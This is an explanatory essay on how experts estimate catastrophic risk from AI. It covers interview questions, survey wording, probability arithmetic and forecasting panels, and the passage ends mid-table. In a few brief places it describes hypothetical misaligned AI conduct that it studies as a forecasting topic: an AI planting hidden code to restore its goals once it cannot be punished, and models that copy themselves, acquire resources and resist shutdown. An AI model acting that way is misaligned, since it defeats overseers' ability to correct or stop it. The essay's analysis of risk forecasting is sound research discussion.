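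Kruel later dropped "badly done" and asked about extinction within 100 years. He added the time limit after Kevin Korb, an AI researcher, objected that humanity is certain to die out eventually. William Uther, another AI researcher, asked in *Q&A with experts on risks from AI 3* whether "human-level" described a machine before or after 20 years of humanlike training. Kruel's final wording referred instead to AI about as good as humans, "or better, perhaps unevenly", at science, mathematics, engineering and programming.

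One reader suggested splitting each hypothetical question in two, so that people would first say how likely the assumptions were and then what would follow from them. Kruel worried that asking people to assume a dangerous AI would lead them to the desired answer. His final list left out the milestone question, the only one about something people could observe.

### Demski's five conditions

Demski disliked the question but tried to answer it with a number. He described one way a human-level AI might wipe out humanity and guessed the probability of each of its conditions.

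| Condition | Probability |
|---|---|
| The AI is autonomous, with long-term goals | 0.1 |
| Nobody has socialised it | 0.1 |
| It works out how to use spare computing power on the internet | 0.9 |
| It has a goal that implies human extinction | 0.5 |
| It has no peers of similar ability | 0.1 |

The product is 0.00045. Demski rounded this up to 0.001, or 1 in 1,000, to allow for other scenarios.

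Demski thought an AI of merely human ability was very unlikely to cause extinction, even if someone explicitly gave it that goal. He thought a somewhat more intelligent AI would pose some risk but could achieve many goals by cooperating with people, while a vastly more intelligent one would need them less. His threshold distribution therefore has very little probability at human level and more at levels well above it. By contrast, Yoshua Bengio argues in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* that an AI could be catastrophically dangerous without surpassing humans in every ability, provided it can manipulate people or pay them to do things.

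Demski thought an AI's access to computers largely determined how fast it could get from human level to the dangerous region. He put the chance of massive superhuman intelligence within hours, days or five years at "very near zero" unless the AI copied itself or otherwise gained processing power, in which case his figures were 1%, 5% and 90%. The AI in Kruel's question had an internet connection, and Demski listed a 90% chance that it would find spare computing power there. If both 90% figures apply to the same AI, its chance of massive superhuman intelligence within five years is about 81%.

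Another reader questioned the factor of 0.1 for an unsocialised AI. Demski expected people to withhold what an AI wanted when it behaved badly, which might lead it to bring its goals closer to theirs. The reader suggested it could instead plant hidden code to restore its original goals once nobody could punish it. Demski conceded that his argument depended on the AI being too immature to hide its feelings, and would work only for some designs. Raising the factor to 0.5 would multiply the whole estimate by five.

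### What the multiplication leaves out

The product is the probability that all five conditions hold, not the probability of extinction. Humanity might also die out because several AIs cooperated against it, or because a person directed an AI with no long-term goals of its own. By rounding up to 0.001, Demski allowed only 0.00055 for all such alternatives combined. He also thought extinction was likely but not certain even if all five conditions held, but he left out a factor for this, which would have lowered the result.

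The conditions also depend on one another. Demski himself noted that an AI with many peers was more likely to be socialised. To multiply the probabilities correctly, a forecaster must estimate each one assuming that the earlier conditions hold.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that one secretive developer gets far ahead of everyone else. If that happens, its AI may be autonomous, unsocialised and without peers, each with an independent probability of 55%. Otherwise, each probability is 5%. Each condition then has an overall probability of 10%, as in Demski's list, but the probability that all three hold is about 1.7%, compared with 0.1% from multiplying the three overall probabilities. With his other two factors unchanged, the final product is about 0.0075, nearly 17 times his figure.

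Adding a condition that is less than certain always lowers the product of the probabilities. The lower figure is correct for the more specific story, but the forecaster can't present it as the probability of extinction by any route. Splitting one condition into smaller steps should leave the product unchanged, but in practice the product often falls because people are reluctant to give very high probabilities. If a catastrophe requires ten steps, each 98% likely once the earlier ones have happened, its probability is 82%. A forecaster who won't go above 80% for any step will get at most 11%.

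Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* illustrates the error with an election. The forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination, and gave him a 50% chance at each, which makes 1.6% overall. Once Trump had passed four, Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets gave him about 75%. A low initial forecast might still have been reasonable. The mistake was to keep the later stages at 50% even assuming Trump had passed the earlier ones. The article also points out that a motivated sceptic will be tempted to list more stages.

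*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage fallacy* explains that people who fear AI can make the opposite mistake by listing many separate routes to disaster. Ten independent routes with a 5% chance each give a total chance of 40%. If the true chance of each is 1%, the total should be just under 10%. With either mistake, small errors in the individual estimates add up to a large error in the answer.

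Demski's first published calculation included an extra factor of 0.1 by mistake, which made the product 0.000045 and his final estimate 0.0001. After a reader noticed the error, his final estimate rose tenfold, to 0.001. He seems to have found both estimates believable, so his intuition was not a good check on the arithmetic.

Demski had doubts about the method. Some years earlier, Yudkowsky had asked him by phone whether he would publish the correct logic for AI if he found it. Demski said yes, and Yudkowsky considered it too risky to work with him. Demski then tried to calculate whether he should continue working in AI, and found only a slight case for continuing. He later attributed that result to anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to one's starting point, which in his case was the belief that AI was terribly risky. The risk estimate he gave Kruel was much lower, but he wondered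 whether he had found so many factors that reduced the risk because he had been looking for them.

### The same question, different milestones

Demski named no milestone, saying that predictions about AI research had mostly been wrong. Tim Finin, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, gave the same 0.001 probability of extinction but did name a milestone. Michael Littman, who studies how machines learn from rewards, also named one in *Q&A with Michael Littman on risks from AI*, as did Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind.

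| Interviewee | Extinction | Massive superhuman intelligence within five years of human level | Milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demski | 0.1% | Very near zero, or 90% with more processing power | None |
| Finin | 0.1% | 1% | Passing a well-constructed, open-ended Turing test |
| Littman | "Epsilon" (too small to state) | 1% | "Slightly subhuman intelligence?" |
| Legg | "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" | No figure | Learning a very wide range of games from raw sights and sounds, and transferring understanding between them |

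In a Turing test, a machine tries to converse well enough to pass for a person. If a machine passed Finin's version of the test, he should expect human-level AI within five years. Demski would not necessarily have to change his forecast dates in response, even though he and Finin gave identical probabilities of extinction.

Littman saw human intelligence as layers of interacting subsystems, and thought that getting each one right would bring very little visible improvement. He therefore expected the last five years before human-level AI to be "pretty boring", like a child's development between 12 and 17. If he was right, people who waited for a dramatic warning would wait too long.

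Legg's milestone is easier to observe, though he said only that "we'll be getting close" once a machine reached it. A resolution criterion would have to specify how many games count as a wide range and how much understanding the machine must transfer.

Daniel Burfoot, a reader who answered the questions in a comment on XiXiDu's interview with Schmidhuber, proposed as a milestone a program that beats a chess master without having been explicitly designed for chess. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaZero taught itself chess from the rules alone and beat one of the strongest chess programs, which was already better than any human. If AlphaZero meets Burfoot's description, he should have expected human-level AI by 2022, yet he had estimated a 50% chance of it by 2150. But DeepMind had chosen chess as one of AlphaZero's games and built in the rules, so Burfoot could reasonably reply that it doesn't count.

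### Why the numbers can't be combined

Averaging the extinction column would mix answers to different questions. Littman restated the question as a conditional probability before answering it. Legg received a version about "negative consequences", which Kruel defined as human extinction, and Legg's range referred to extinction within about a year of human-level AI. Pei Wang, an AGI researcher, refused to give a number because he thought "probability" had no mathematical meaning here. The interviewer for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a series of 17 expert interviews, also found that people were often answering subtly different questions. Fixed wording makes survey answers easier to compare, although small changes in wording can still shift the results.

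Interviews also make it hard to tell whether someone has changed their mind. Demski said he had doubled and halved his dates for human-level AI within minutes. Legg gave 2028 as the year by which human-level AI was 50% likely, and later told TIME that he had first made this prediction more than two decades earlier. In *Why AI isn't as scary as you think with Michael Littman* (2025), a podcast from the Canadian AI institute Amii, Littman still sounded unworried and said that people are in charge and programs are not. But he had answered "epsilon" in the original interview, so there is no earlier figure to compare with his later view.

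The written reasons are still useful. From the probabilities alone, Demski and Finin would appear to agree, and Loveland's 95% would look like extreme alarm. Demski's explanation also gives a developer something to act on, because he thought the danger depended heavily on whether a human-level AI could get more computing power.

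## Surveys that state a level of AI and ask about catastrophe

Kruel let each interviewee imagine how capable a "badly done" AI would be. Other researchers have described a level of AI in the question and asked how likely a catastrophe is if AI reaches that level. Each answer is then a point on the respondent's risk curve, provided everyone pictures the same machine.

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran a large survey of this kind in October 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the answers of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. The team had emailed about 18,500 people and offered each $50, and 15% responded. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", so that people who worry about AI would not be especially likely to reply. A review of the field, *Artificial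 General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), warns that expert surveys may have a different bias, overrepresenting researchers who are optimistic about AI's potential.

### Every task or every occupation

Each survey respondent read one of two descriptions of full automation, assigned at random. One was of "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The other was of "full automation of labor", which exists when machines could do the same for every occupation. Both groups had to consider what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it.

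| | Answers in 2023 | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 50% date in the 2022 survey | 50% date in the 2016 survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every task | 1,714 | 2027 | 2047 | 2060 | 2061 |
| Every occupation | 774 | 2037 | 2116 | 2164 | 2136 |

Occupations consist of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, but the researchers put it 69 years later. The gap was even wider in 2016 and 2022.

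Grace and colleagues do not know why people gave later dates for occupations than for tasks. Only the people asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The occupation group first had to give dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and to name a job they expected to be among the last to go, which may have made full automation seem further away. In the preprint, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) suggest two more possible reasons. People may think of physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task", or they may have answered about when employers would adopt the machines, despite the instructions.

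If danger begins once machines can do everything people can do, the answers about tasks imply an even chance of reaching that point within 24 years of the survey, compared with 93 years for the answers about occupations.

The raw answers differ just as much. Adamczewski shows that the median respondent gave full automation of occupations a 2% chance within 20 years, compared with 30% for tasks. Forecasts for occupations were also polarised. Many of the fitted curves were close to 0 for 2080 and 2100, and many others were close to 1, so the combined date of 2116 falls between these two groups. Adamczewski merged the two questions into one estimate, which gives full automation a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. He did this partly because he found that people had reported the task date far more widely than the occupation date. Merging makes it harder to quote dates selectively,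 but we still don't know which machine the respondents had in mind.

### Four questions about extinction

Every respondent also had to assume that high-level machine intelligence would exist at some point, and divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, ranging from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Each person then received one of three further questions at random. All three were about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", but they differed in the cause or the time limit.

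| Question | Answers | Median | Mean | Share giving 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or disempowerment from future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| The same, from human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| The same, from future AI advances within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| Extremely bad long-run outcome, assuming high-level machine intelligence | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

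The median probability was higher for extinction from losing control of AI than for extinction from AI advances in general, even though the first is one case of the second and so can't be more likely. The 2022 survey had produced the same two medians. Grace (2022), in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, called this weird and suggested that it might only be because different people had answered the two questions and the median was close to the divide between 5% and 10%.

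The 2023 figures partly support her. People tend to give round numbers, so a group's median jumps from 5% to 10% once half of the group answers at least 10%. In the two groups, 47% and 51% did, so a small difference in opinion was enough to double the median. But the means also differ by 3.2 percentage points, which would be unusual by chance in samples of this size. Mentioning a loss of control may make a catastrophe easier to imagine.

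The question that assumes high-level machine intelligence had the lowest mean, even though assuming such powerful AI should raise the risk and "extremely bad" covers more than extinction and disempowerment. Perhaps people gave lower figures because they had to divide 100% among five outcomes. Some may also have counted disempowerment as only "on balance bad".

That question is also the only one of the four that states a level of AI. "Future AI advances" could mean anything from the next chatbot to a superintelligence. But the 5% median for high-level machine intelligence is not an estimate of the risk at that level, because respondents were judging its effects "in the long run". In another part of the survey, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at all professions within two years of high-level machine intelligence, and a 60% chance within 30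 years. Someone who expects human-level machines to be safe but their successors to be deadly could therefore give the same 5% as someone who fears the human-level machines themselves.

The 5% doesn't seem to come from a worried minority. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, the median for extinction or disempowerment was also 5% among respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. A different audience gave a much higher answer in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which put an adapted version of the question about future AI advances to people at an event at Harvard University. Their median answer before the event was between 40% and 60%. They had chosen to attend, they picked from ranges instead of writing a number, and their question included the word "unimpeded". They also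 answered more than two years later, after AI had improved considerably.

Grace ran the survey again in 2024, but AI Impacts still described the results as "coming soon" in October 2025, and they don't seem to have appeared since. Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a newer survey favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. In 2023, about 35% of Grace's respondents said that slower progress would make them most optimistic. The difference suggests growing concern, but the questions were different, and wanting a slowdown doesn't indicate what level of AI someone fears.

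### Percentages and odds

The form of the answer can matter even more than the description of the event. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which superforecasters and experts estimated the risk of human extinction, also surveyed college graduates. Among those who gave a percentage, the median chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5%. Others read examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then filled in the X in "1 in X". According to *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), this lowered the median by a factor of 750,000, which makes it about 1 in 15 million.

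Suppose a regulator will accept a 1-in-10,000 chance of extinction. The answer in percent is 500 times her limit, while the answer in odds is 1,500 times lower than it. She would ban the technology or ignore it depending on whether the survey asked for percentages or odds, which its designers might have chosen without much thought.

It isn't obvious which answer is closer to what people believe. Asking for a percentage may lead them to think in whole numbers from 0 to 100, so that 1% feels like the smallest possible answer. The lightning example may lower their answers by suggesting that extinction is comparable to a freak accident. The organisers changed the examples and the form of the answer together, so the comparison doesn't show which change mattered.

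Grace doubts that the effect undermines her own survey. A researcher who believed the risk was 0.0001% but felt obliged to give a whole number would presumably write 0% or 1%, not 5%. Many respondents also wrote 10% or 50%, which are hard to explain as attempts to express a tiny number. And researchers who had thought a lot about the subject, and had probably come across other small risks while doing so, gave similar or somewhat higher figures than the rest. These are good reasons to trust a median of 5% among people with quantitative training. But Grace accepts that many answers of 0% and 1% might stand for tiny fractions of a percent. This matters for danger thresholds because people are likely to give those answers for weak AI systems.

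### Slow and rapid progress

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, now surveys a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) introduced the panel, known as LEAP, in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. In its ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the institute asked about a catastrophe directly caused by AI that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years.

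The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median forecasts of experts on a panel that considered two scenarios for AI progress by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks.

| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
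|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The institute summarises this as a roughly fivefold increase in risk, which fits the forecasts for 2050 and 2100. The risk by 2030 rises more than twelvefold, but from a very small number. Optimists and pessimists agreed in their written reasons that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves less time for policy and society to adapt. They disagreed about whether a catastrophe would be large enough to kill 10% of humanity. Some expected earlier disasters to lead to protective rules before that could happen.

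An expert's risk at each level is p × F(c). If she gave exactly the median answers for 2100 and p is the same in both scenarios, her F must be five times as high at the rapid level as at the slow level. F can't exceed 1, so she must think that p is at least 10% and put at most a 20% chance on the danger threshold T being at or below the level of a capable assistant.

But these medians may not match any one person's forecast. Murphy and colleagues found that disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the total variation across all the forecasts they analysed, and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the other half.

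The scenarios describe AI in 2030, but two of the three forecasts run for decades after that. Even after a slow start, AI could surpass the best humans by 2060, so the 2% for the slow scenario probably includes some risk from much stronger systems. The forecasts for 2030 avoid this problem, but if AI reaches the rapid level only in late 2030, it will have almost no time to cause a catastrophe before the forecast period ends. So none of the six figures is quite the risk from AI at a fixed level. The forecasts are also conditional, so the difference between the scenarios may not equal the danger that rapid progress causes.

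### Where between the two levels the risk rises

Even if these problems disappeared and the 2% and 10% were one forecaster's risks at the two levels, they would be only two points on her risk curve. The curve could still take almost any rising path between them.

| Where the forecaster thinks the risk rises | Slow level | Halfway | Rapid level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just above the slow level | 2% | 10% | 10% |
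| Steadily | 2% | 6% | 10% |
| Just below the rapid level | 2% | 2% | 10% |

Suppose a developer's risk threshold is 4% and its newest system is halfway between the two levels. The first forecaster in the table would say the developer should have stopped long ago, while the last would say it could safely go a good deal further. Both forecasters gave the same answers, so the developer can't use those answers to tell them apart.

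A moderate scenario, like the one the panel used in 2025, would show how much of the rise comes before and after the halfway point. If a forecaster believed in a single sudden jump, an interviewer could keep halving the range that contains it, and three extra questions would narrow that range to an eighth of its original width. But each new level has to be described so that all the forecasters picture the same AI, and AI Impacts found that even "every task" and "every occupation" could produce dates decades apart.

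"Halfway" is unclear because the rapid scenario combines many abilities that may not arrive at the same time. One AI might surpass the best scientists while robots still struggle with plumbing, and another might control robots that are good plumbers but fall short of the best scientists. Both are between the two scenarios, but a forecaster who fears AI-designed weapons would worry much more about the first. Her answers of 2% and 10% don't show which ability accounts for the difference.

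To combine the scenarios into an overall risk, readers would need the probability of each one. A comment on the announcement *Introducing LEAP* points out that the panel's experts instead forecast what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario in December 2030 as the best match to reality. The 28% for slow progress that *A major flaw* reports from 2025 is therefore a predicted share of the panel. An expert who was certain that 30% of the panel would choose "slow" and 70% "moderate" would answer 30% for "slow", even though she was sure that most of the panel would reject it. The institute agreed to correct its report to make clear that the figures concern the best-matching scenario.

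### What counts as a catastrophe from AI

Forecasts depend on the size of the harm as well as the level of AI. The panel also estimated the chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause at least $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. But even assuming rapid progress, the experts put the chance of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity by the same year at no more than 5%.

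In a separate study, summarised in the LessWrong post *New paper*, 272 AI experts judged that catastrophic outcomes were more than 10% likely if business continued as usual. They used a much lower bar for catastrophe than LEAP did, so the contrast with LEAP's results is less alarming than it sounds. An event counted if it caused more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. When either condition is enough, the one that is easier to meet largely determines the forecast, and a computer attack could conceivably cost $100 billion without killing anyone.

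Forecasters must also decide which catastrophes to attribute to AI. Assuming rapid progress, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 15% from any cause and 10% from AI. The institute also calculated AI's share of the total risk for each respondent, and the median share was 67% with rapid progress and about 30% with slow progress. Respondents who gave AI a large share argued that it is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that it is hard to imagine a catastrophe without it. Those who gave it a smaller share considered the other dangers substantial risks in their own right. If a terrorist releases a virus after asking a chatbot for help with one step, the two groups might disagree about whether to attribute the deaths to AI.

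Cybercrime is easier to measure than catastrophe. The median expert expected cybercrime losses reported to the FBI to rise from nearly $21 billion in 2025 to $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow, and to $70 billion if it is rapid. Expected losses were therefore 52% higher in the rapid scenario than in the slow one, while catastrophic risk rose fivefold. This suggests that a forecaster's risk curve for an everyday harm may be a poor guide to her curve for a catastrophe. The cybercrime forecasts have the advantage that someone can score them in a few years, but only those for the scenario closest to what happens.

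### Forecasting a government's decision

Nobody can observe T directly, so the institute also asked when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 25% chance of this happening by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. The median superforecaster also gave 50% by 2030.

On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government issued an export-control directive that suspended access by any foreign national to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. The directive did not meet the resolution criterion, which required a government to restrict a system's release, because Anthropic had already released both models. If the same order had come before the release, it might have resolved the question immediately, even though the models' capabilities would have been the same.

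Forecasters who expected an early restriction took Anthropic's earlier decision to withhold its Mythos model as evidence that AI was already dangerously capable. They also thought the EU might act soon, because its AI Act would give it new powers in August 2026. Those who expected a later date replied that governments usually regulate how people use a technology, not its release, and that voluntary restraint by companies takes the place of state action. Anthropic's decision in November to pause the general release of new advanced models is an example of such restraint. The dates could therefore reflect forecasters' beliefs about how governments work as well as their beliefs about whether AI is already dangerous.

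Suppose Rosa and Tom both calculate a 50% chance that governments will restrict a release by 2030. Rosa is 80% sure that some system will have passed T by then. She puts the chance of a restriction at 60% if one has and 10% if none has. Tom thinks there is only a 10% chance that a system will have passed T. He puts the chance of a restriction at 95% if one has, but still at 45% if none has, because he thinks governments are easily frightened.

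If a government then restricts a release in 2029, Rosa should become 96% sure that a system has passed T, while Tom should be only 19% sure. They made the same forecast despite holding almost opposite views about AI, and they would still disagree after the event they were forecasting. An interviewer could tell their views apart by asking how often governments would restrict releases if AI were dangerous and, though this question is easy to forget, how often they would do so if it weren't.

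### Forecasting what OpenAI would declare

A survey by AI Digest asked people to forecast whether OpenAI would raise the risk levels it assigned to its own models during 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses the answers of the survey's 421 participants, most of whom had heard of it through AI Digest's monthly newsletter or on X.

Three-quarters of them gave more than a 10% chance that high-level machine intelligence would lead to extremely bad outcomes such as extinction, whereas 38% of the researchers in Grace's 2023 survey gave 10% or more. Half of the respondents expected such machines by 2030. Accounts of how the survey defined high-level machine intelligence differ. Epoch AI quotes a definition that requires machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and adds that this seems to include robotics. The AI Futures Project's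 *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, which announces the next edition of the survey, describes the same forecasts as predictions about AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task. A forecaster who expects robots to lag behind would give quite different dates for these two milestones.

OpenAI's framework at the time had four levels, from low to critical, in each of four areas.

| Area | Change in OpenAI's risk level | Median forecast | Did it happen in 2025? |
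|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Yes |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Medium to high | 30% | Yes |
| Model autonomy | Low to medium | 65% | Yes |
| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | No answer |

On the three questions that resolved, the median forecasts had an average Brier penalty of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. Three questions are far too few to judge skill, but the same people predicted several benchmark scores much more accurately. For instance, they expected the best AI to score 40% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and it scored 40.7%.

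Forecasters were most wrong about weapons. A model could reach the high level either by enabling an expert to develop a novel threat or by giving enough help to someone with basic training. Many forecasters argued that novel threats were a long way off, and Epoch AI thinks they were right. But they also doubted that a model could meaningfully help people with basic training, which turned out to be the easier route. As with deaths and dollars, the forecast depended on whichever condition was easier to meet.

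Some participants also thought that OpenAI would be reluctant to report a higher risk. Their single percentage combines a forecast of what the models could do with a forecast of what the company would be willing to say about them. The same worry affected their forecast for Cybench, a benchmark of professional hacking problems, because many of them expected companies to avoid publishing high scores that would attract scrutiny. The median forecast was 62%, and the best score turned out to be 82%.

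The question about persuasion asked forecasters to predict a declaration by OpenAI. It never resolved, because OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in April 2025 and stopped making that declaration. The forecasters therefore could not find out who was right, whether or not AI became dangerously persuasive that year.

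## Sceptical and concerned forecasters name events that would change their minds

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together people with opposite views on AI risk and had them look for evidence that would make each side more or less afraid of AI. A forecast of what a government or a company will declare doesn't reveal such evidence. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, call this joint search by opponents an adversarial collaboration.

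### Two groups chosen to disagree

The project followed the institute's 2022 persuasion tournament. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion there had hardly brought the views of specialists and superforecasters closer together. Critics suspected that the two sides had not spent enough time on each other's arguments, so the institute tried again with fewer people and more help.

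The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. In the tournament, each had put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 below 1% and had explained the forecast well. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject, and the organisers expected them to put the chance above 10%. The organisers began their search for this group with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project. Because the organisers chose participants who disagreed, the size of the gap between the groups is not evidence of how experts in general are divided.

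The debate lasted eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it and the median concerned participant 31. Every two weeks, each person had a video call with someone from the other group, where they had to summarise each other's views and suggest events that might change their minds. In a closing survey, the groups described each other's arguments fairly well. But a reader who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the sceptics had left out the concerned group's first argument, that many things must go right for humanity to survive.

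Everyone forecast the chance that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. The term meant either human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy of less than $1 trillion a year.

| Group | Median before | Median after | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

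Even this slight narrowing had little to do with the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously. OpenAI had released GPT-4 only weeks before the project began. Adversarial collaborations in other fields seem somewhat better at changing beliefs. About 34% of the scholars surveyed for *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reported that beliefs had shifted, and another 41% said it was complicated. But some of those scholars could run new studies together to test their theories, which isn't possible for forecasts about the year 2100.

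### From an event to a number

Participants and organisers came up with about 250 events that might divide the two views. Every two weeks, the organisers turned roughly 11 of the most promising into forecasting questions, nearly all of which resolve by 2030. Forecasters spent about ten minutes on each of these and about an hour on each of four more detailed questions.

For every question, a forecaster gave three numbers: her current risk estimate, the chance of the event, and her risk estimate if the event happens. The organisers then calculated her estimate if it doesn't happen, which the other three numbers determine:

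risk if it doesn't happen = (current risk − chance × risk if it happens) / (1 − chance)

The Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab*, a public collection of the study's data and code, includes the example of a sceptic with the alias Eve. One question was about AI's part in the costliest cyberattacks and about a security breach that killed or injured at least a hundred people. Eve put the chance of a "yes" at 15%, and she estimated existential risk at 3% both overall and if the answer was "yes". The formula therefore gives 3% for a "no" as well, so neither answer would change her estimate.

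Rosenberg and colleagues define a question's "value of discrimination" as the amount by which two people's disagreement should shrink, on average, once they know the answer.

| | Hana | Luis | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of the event | 50% | 10% | |
| Current risk | 20% | 2% | 18 points |
| Risk if the event happens | 30% | 11% | 19 points |
| Risk if it doesn't happen | 10% | 1% | 9 points |

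To average the last two gaps, one needs a single probability for the event. The study uses the geometric mean of the two people's odds. Hana's odds are 1 to 1 and Luis's are 1 to 9, so the mean is 1 to 3, or 25%. The expected gap is then

0.25 × 19 + 0.75 × 9 = 11.5 points

The question should therefore close 6.5 of the 18 points, or 36% of the gap.

The study's own measure also takes account of ratios, because a move from 0.1% to 0.2% can matter more than a move from 15% to 18%. It adds up what each person would gain, in a logarithmic scoring rule, by switching to the other's forecast if the other is right. If their risk estimates are a and b, this comes to

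disagreement = (a − b) × (log odds of a − log odds of b)

With logarithms to base 10, Hana and Luis start at 0.196 and can expect to end at 0.096, a reduction of 51%.

A question can score above zero on this measure only if the two people disagree about how likely the event is. Suppose Luis also gave the event a 50% chance, with a risk of 3% if it happens and 1% if it doesn't. The gaps would be 27 points and 9 points, which average 18, the same as the original gap. A consistent forecaster never expects her own estimate to rise or fall on average, so two people who agree on the event's probability can't expect learning the outcome to bring them closer. The logarithmic version has the same property. Searching for high scores therefore means looking for disagreements about the near future that also matter for the distant future.

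### What each group wants to know

The table shows the median answers for six of the questions. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated each median separately, so the numbers in a row may come from different people and may not be exactly consistent with each other.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance | Risk if yes | Risk if no | Sceptics: chance | Risk if yes | Risk if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
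| An evaluator finds three dangerous abilities in AI | 25% | 25% | 22.8% | 1% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 6% | 32.4% | 3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster puts AI risk at 5% or more | 30% | 28% | 16.7% | 5% | 1% | 0.02% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for a year | 11.5% | 40% | 18.9% | 2% | 0.2% | 0.12% |
| Top superforecasters think technology able to cause extinction is at least 90% likely by 2100 | 40% | 25% | 25% | 20% | 0.75% | 0.19% |
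| The US economy grows by at least 4% a year on average | 25% | 25% | 25% | 10% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Among the questions that resolve by 2030, the most informative for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. A sceptic may reason, without simply deferring to other superforecasters, that if they become alarmed, they will have seen something that would alarm her too. But a change of mind in one camp has less effect on the other. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered the question about alignment researchers (people who try to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend) would not change their forecasts at all. That question would probably push the groups further apart, because the concerned group would become less worried if the researchers did and more worried if they didn't, while most sceptics would not move.

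The median member of each group found no value in some popular indicators, including rapid US economic growth and a US law requiring tests of AI systems before release. Forecasters pointed out that 4% growth had happened before without AI and might be a good or a bad sign.

### The three abilities

One of the best questions for bringing the groups together was whether METR or a project with similar aims would find certain abilities in the most advanced AI models by the end of 2030. (METR was then called ARC Evals.) The evaluator must conclude that the models can do all of the following:

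- make detailed, workable plans for copying themselves without direct human help
- obtain for themselves the physical, digital or other resources they need to run and to make copies
- resist attempts to shut them down when they are running outside a controlled environment

The models must show these abilities in real conditions or in tests that closely simulate them. The evaluator decides what counts as effective, and if evaluators disagree, a panel works out what most of them believe.

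It is uncertain whether the evidence up to late 2026 meets this criterion. OpenAI's September announcement about Astra is not enough, because it came from the developer and was about hacking. METR's time horizons don't show whether a model can survive on its own, and its November review of Anthropic was about the pace of AI research. Answering "yes" would require an evaluator's conclusion about all three abilities.

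The ability to resist shutdown is the hardest to judge, because it could mean anything from starting a second copy when someone switches off the first to breaking into well-guarded computing centres and running there unnoticed. Two concerned participants thought this part much harder than the others, and one explained that a model using rented computers would leave traceable records. But a sceptic expected safety organisations to have strong incentives to decide that a model had technically qualified.

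### Where the 1.2 points come from

The study had 121 possible pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant. For 49 of them, one of two versions of the question about the three abilities best narrowed their disagreement. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate the question's effect with the median pair, whom they call Blake and Yael.

| | Yael (concerned) | Blake (sceptic) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
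| Chance that an evaluator finds the abilities | 31.5% | 15% | |
| Current risk | 22.9% | 0.20% | 22.7 points |
| Risk if an evaluator finds them | 30.5% | 0.22% | 30.3 points |
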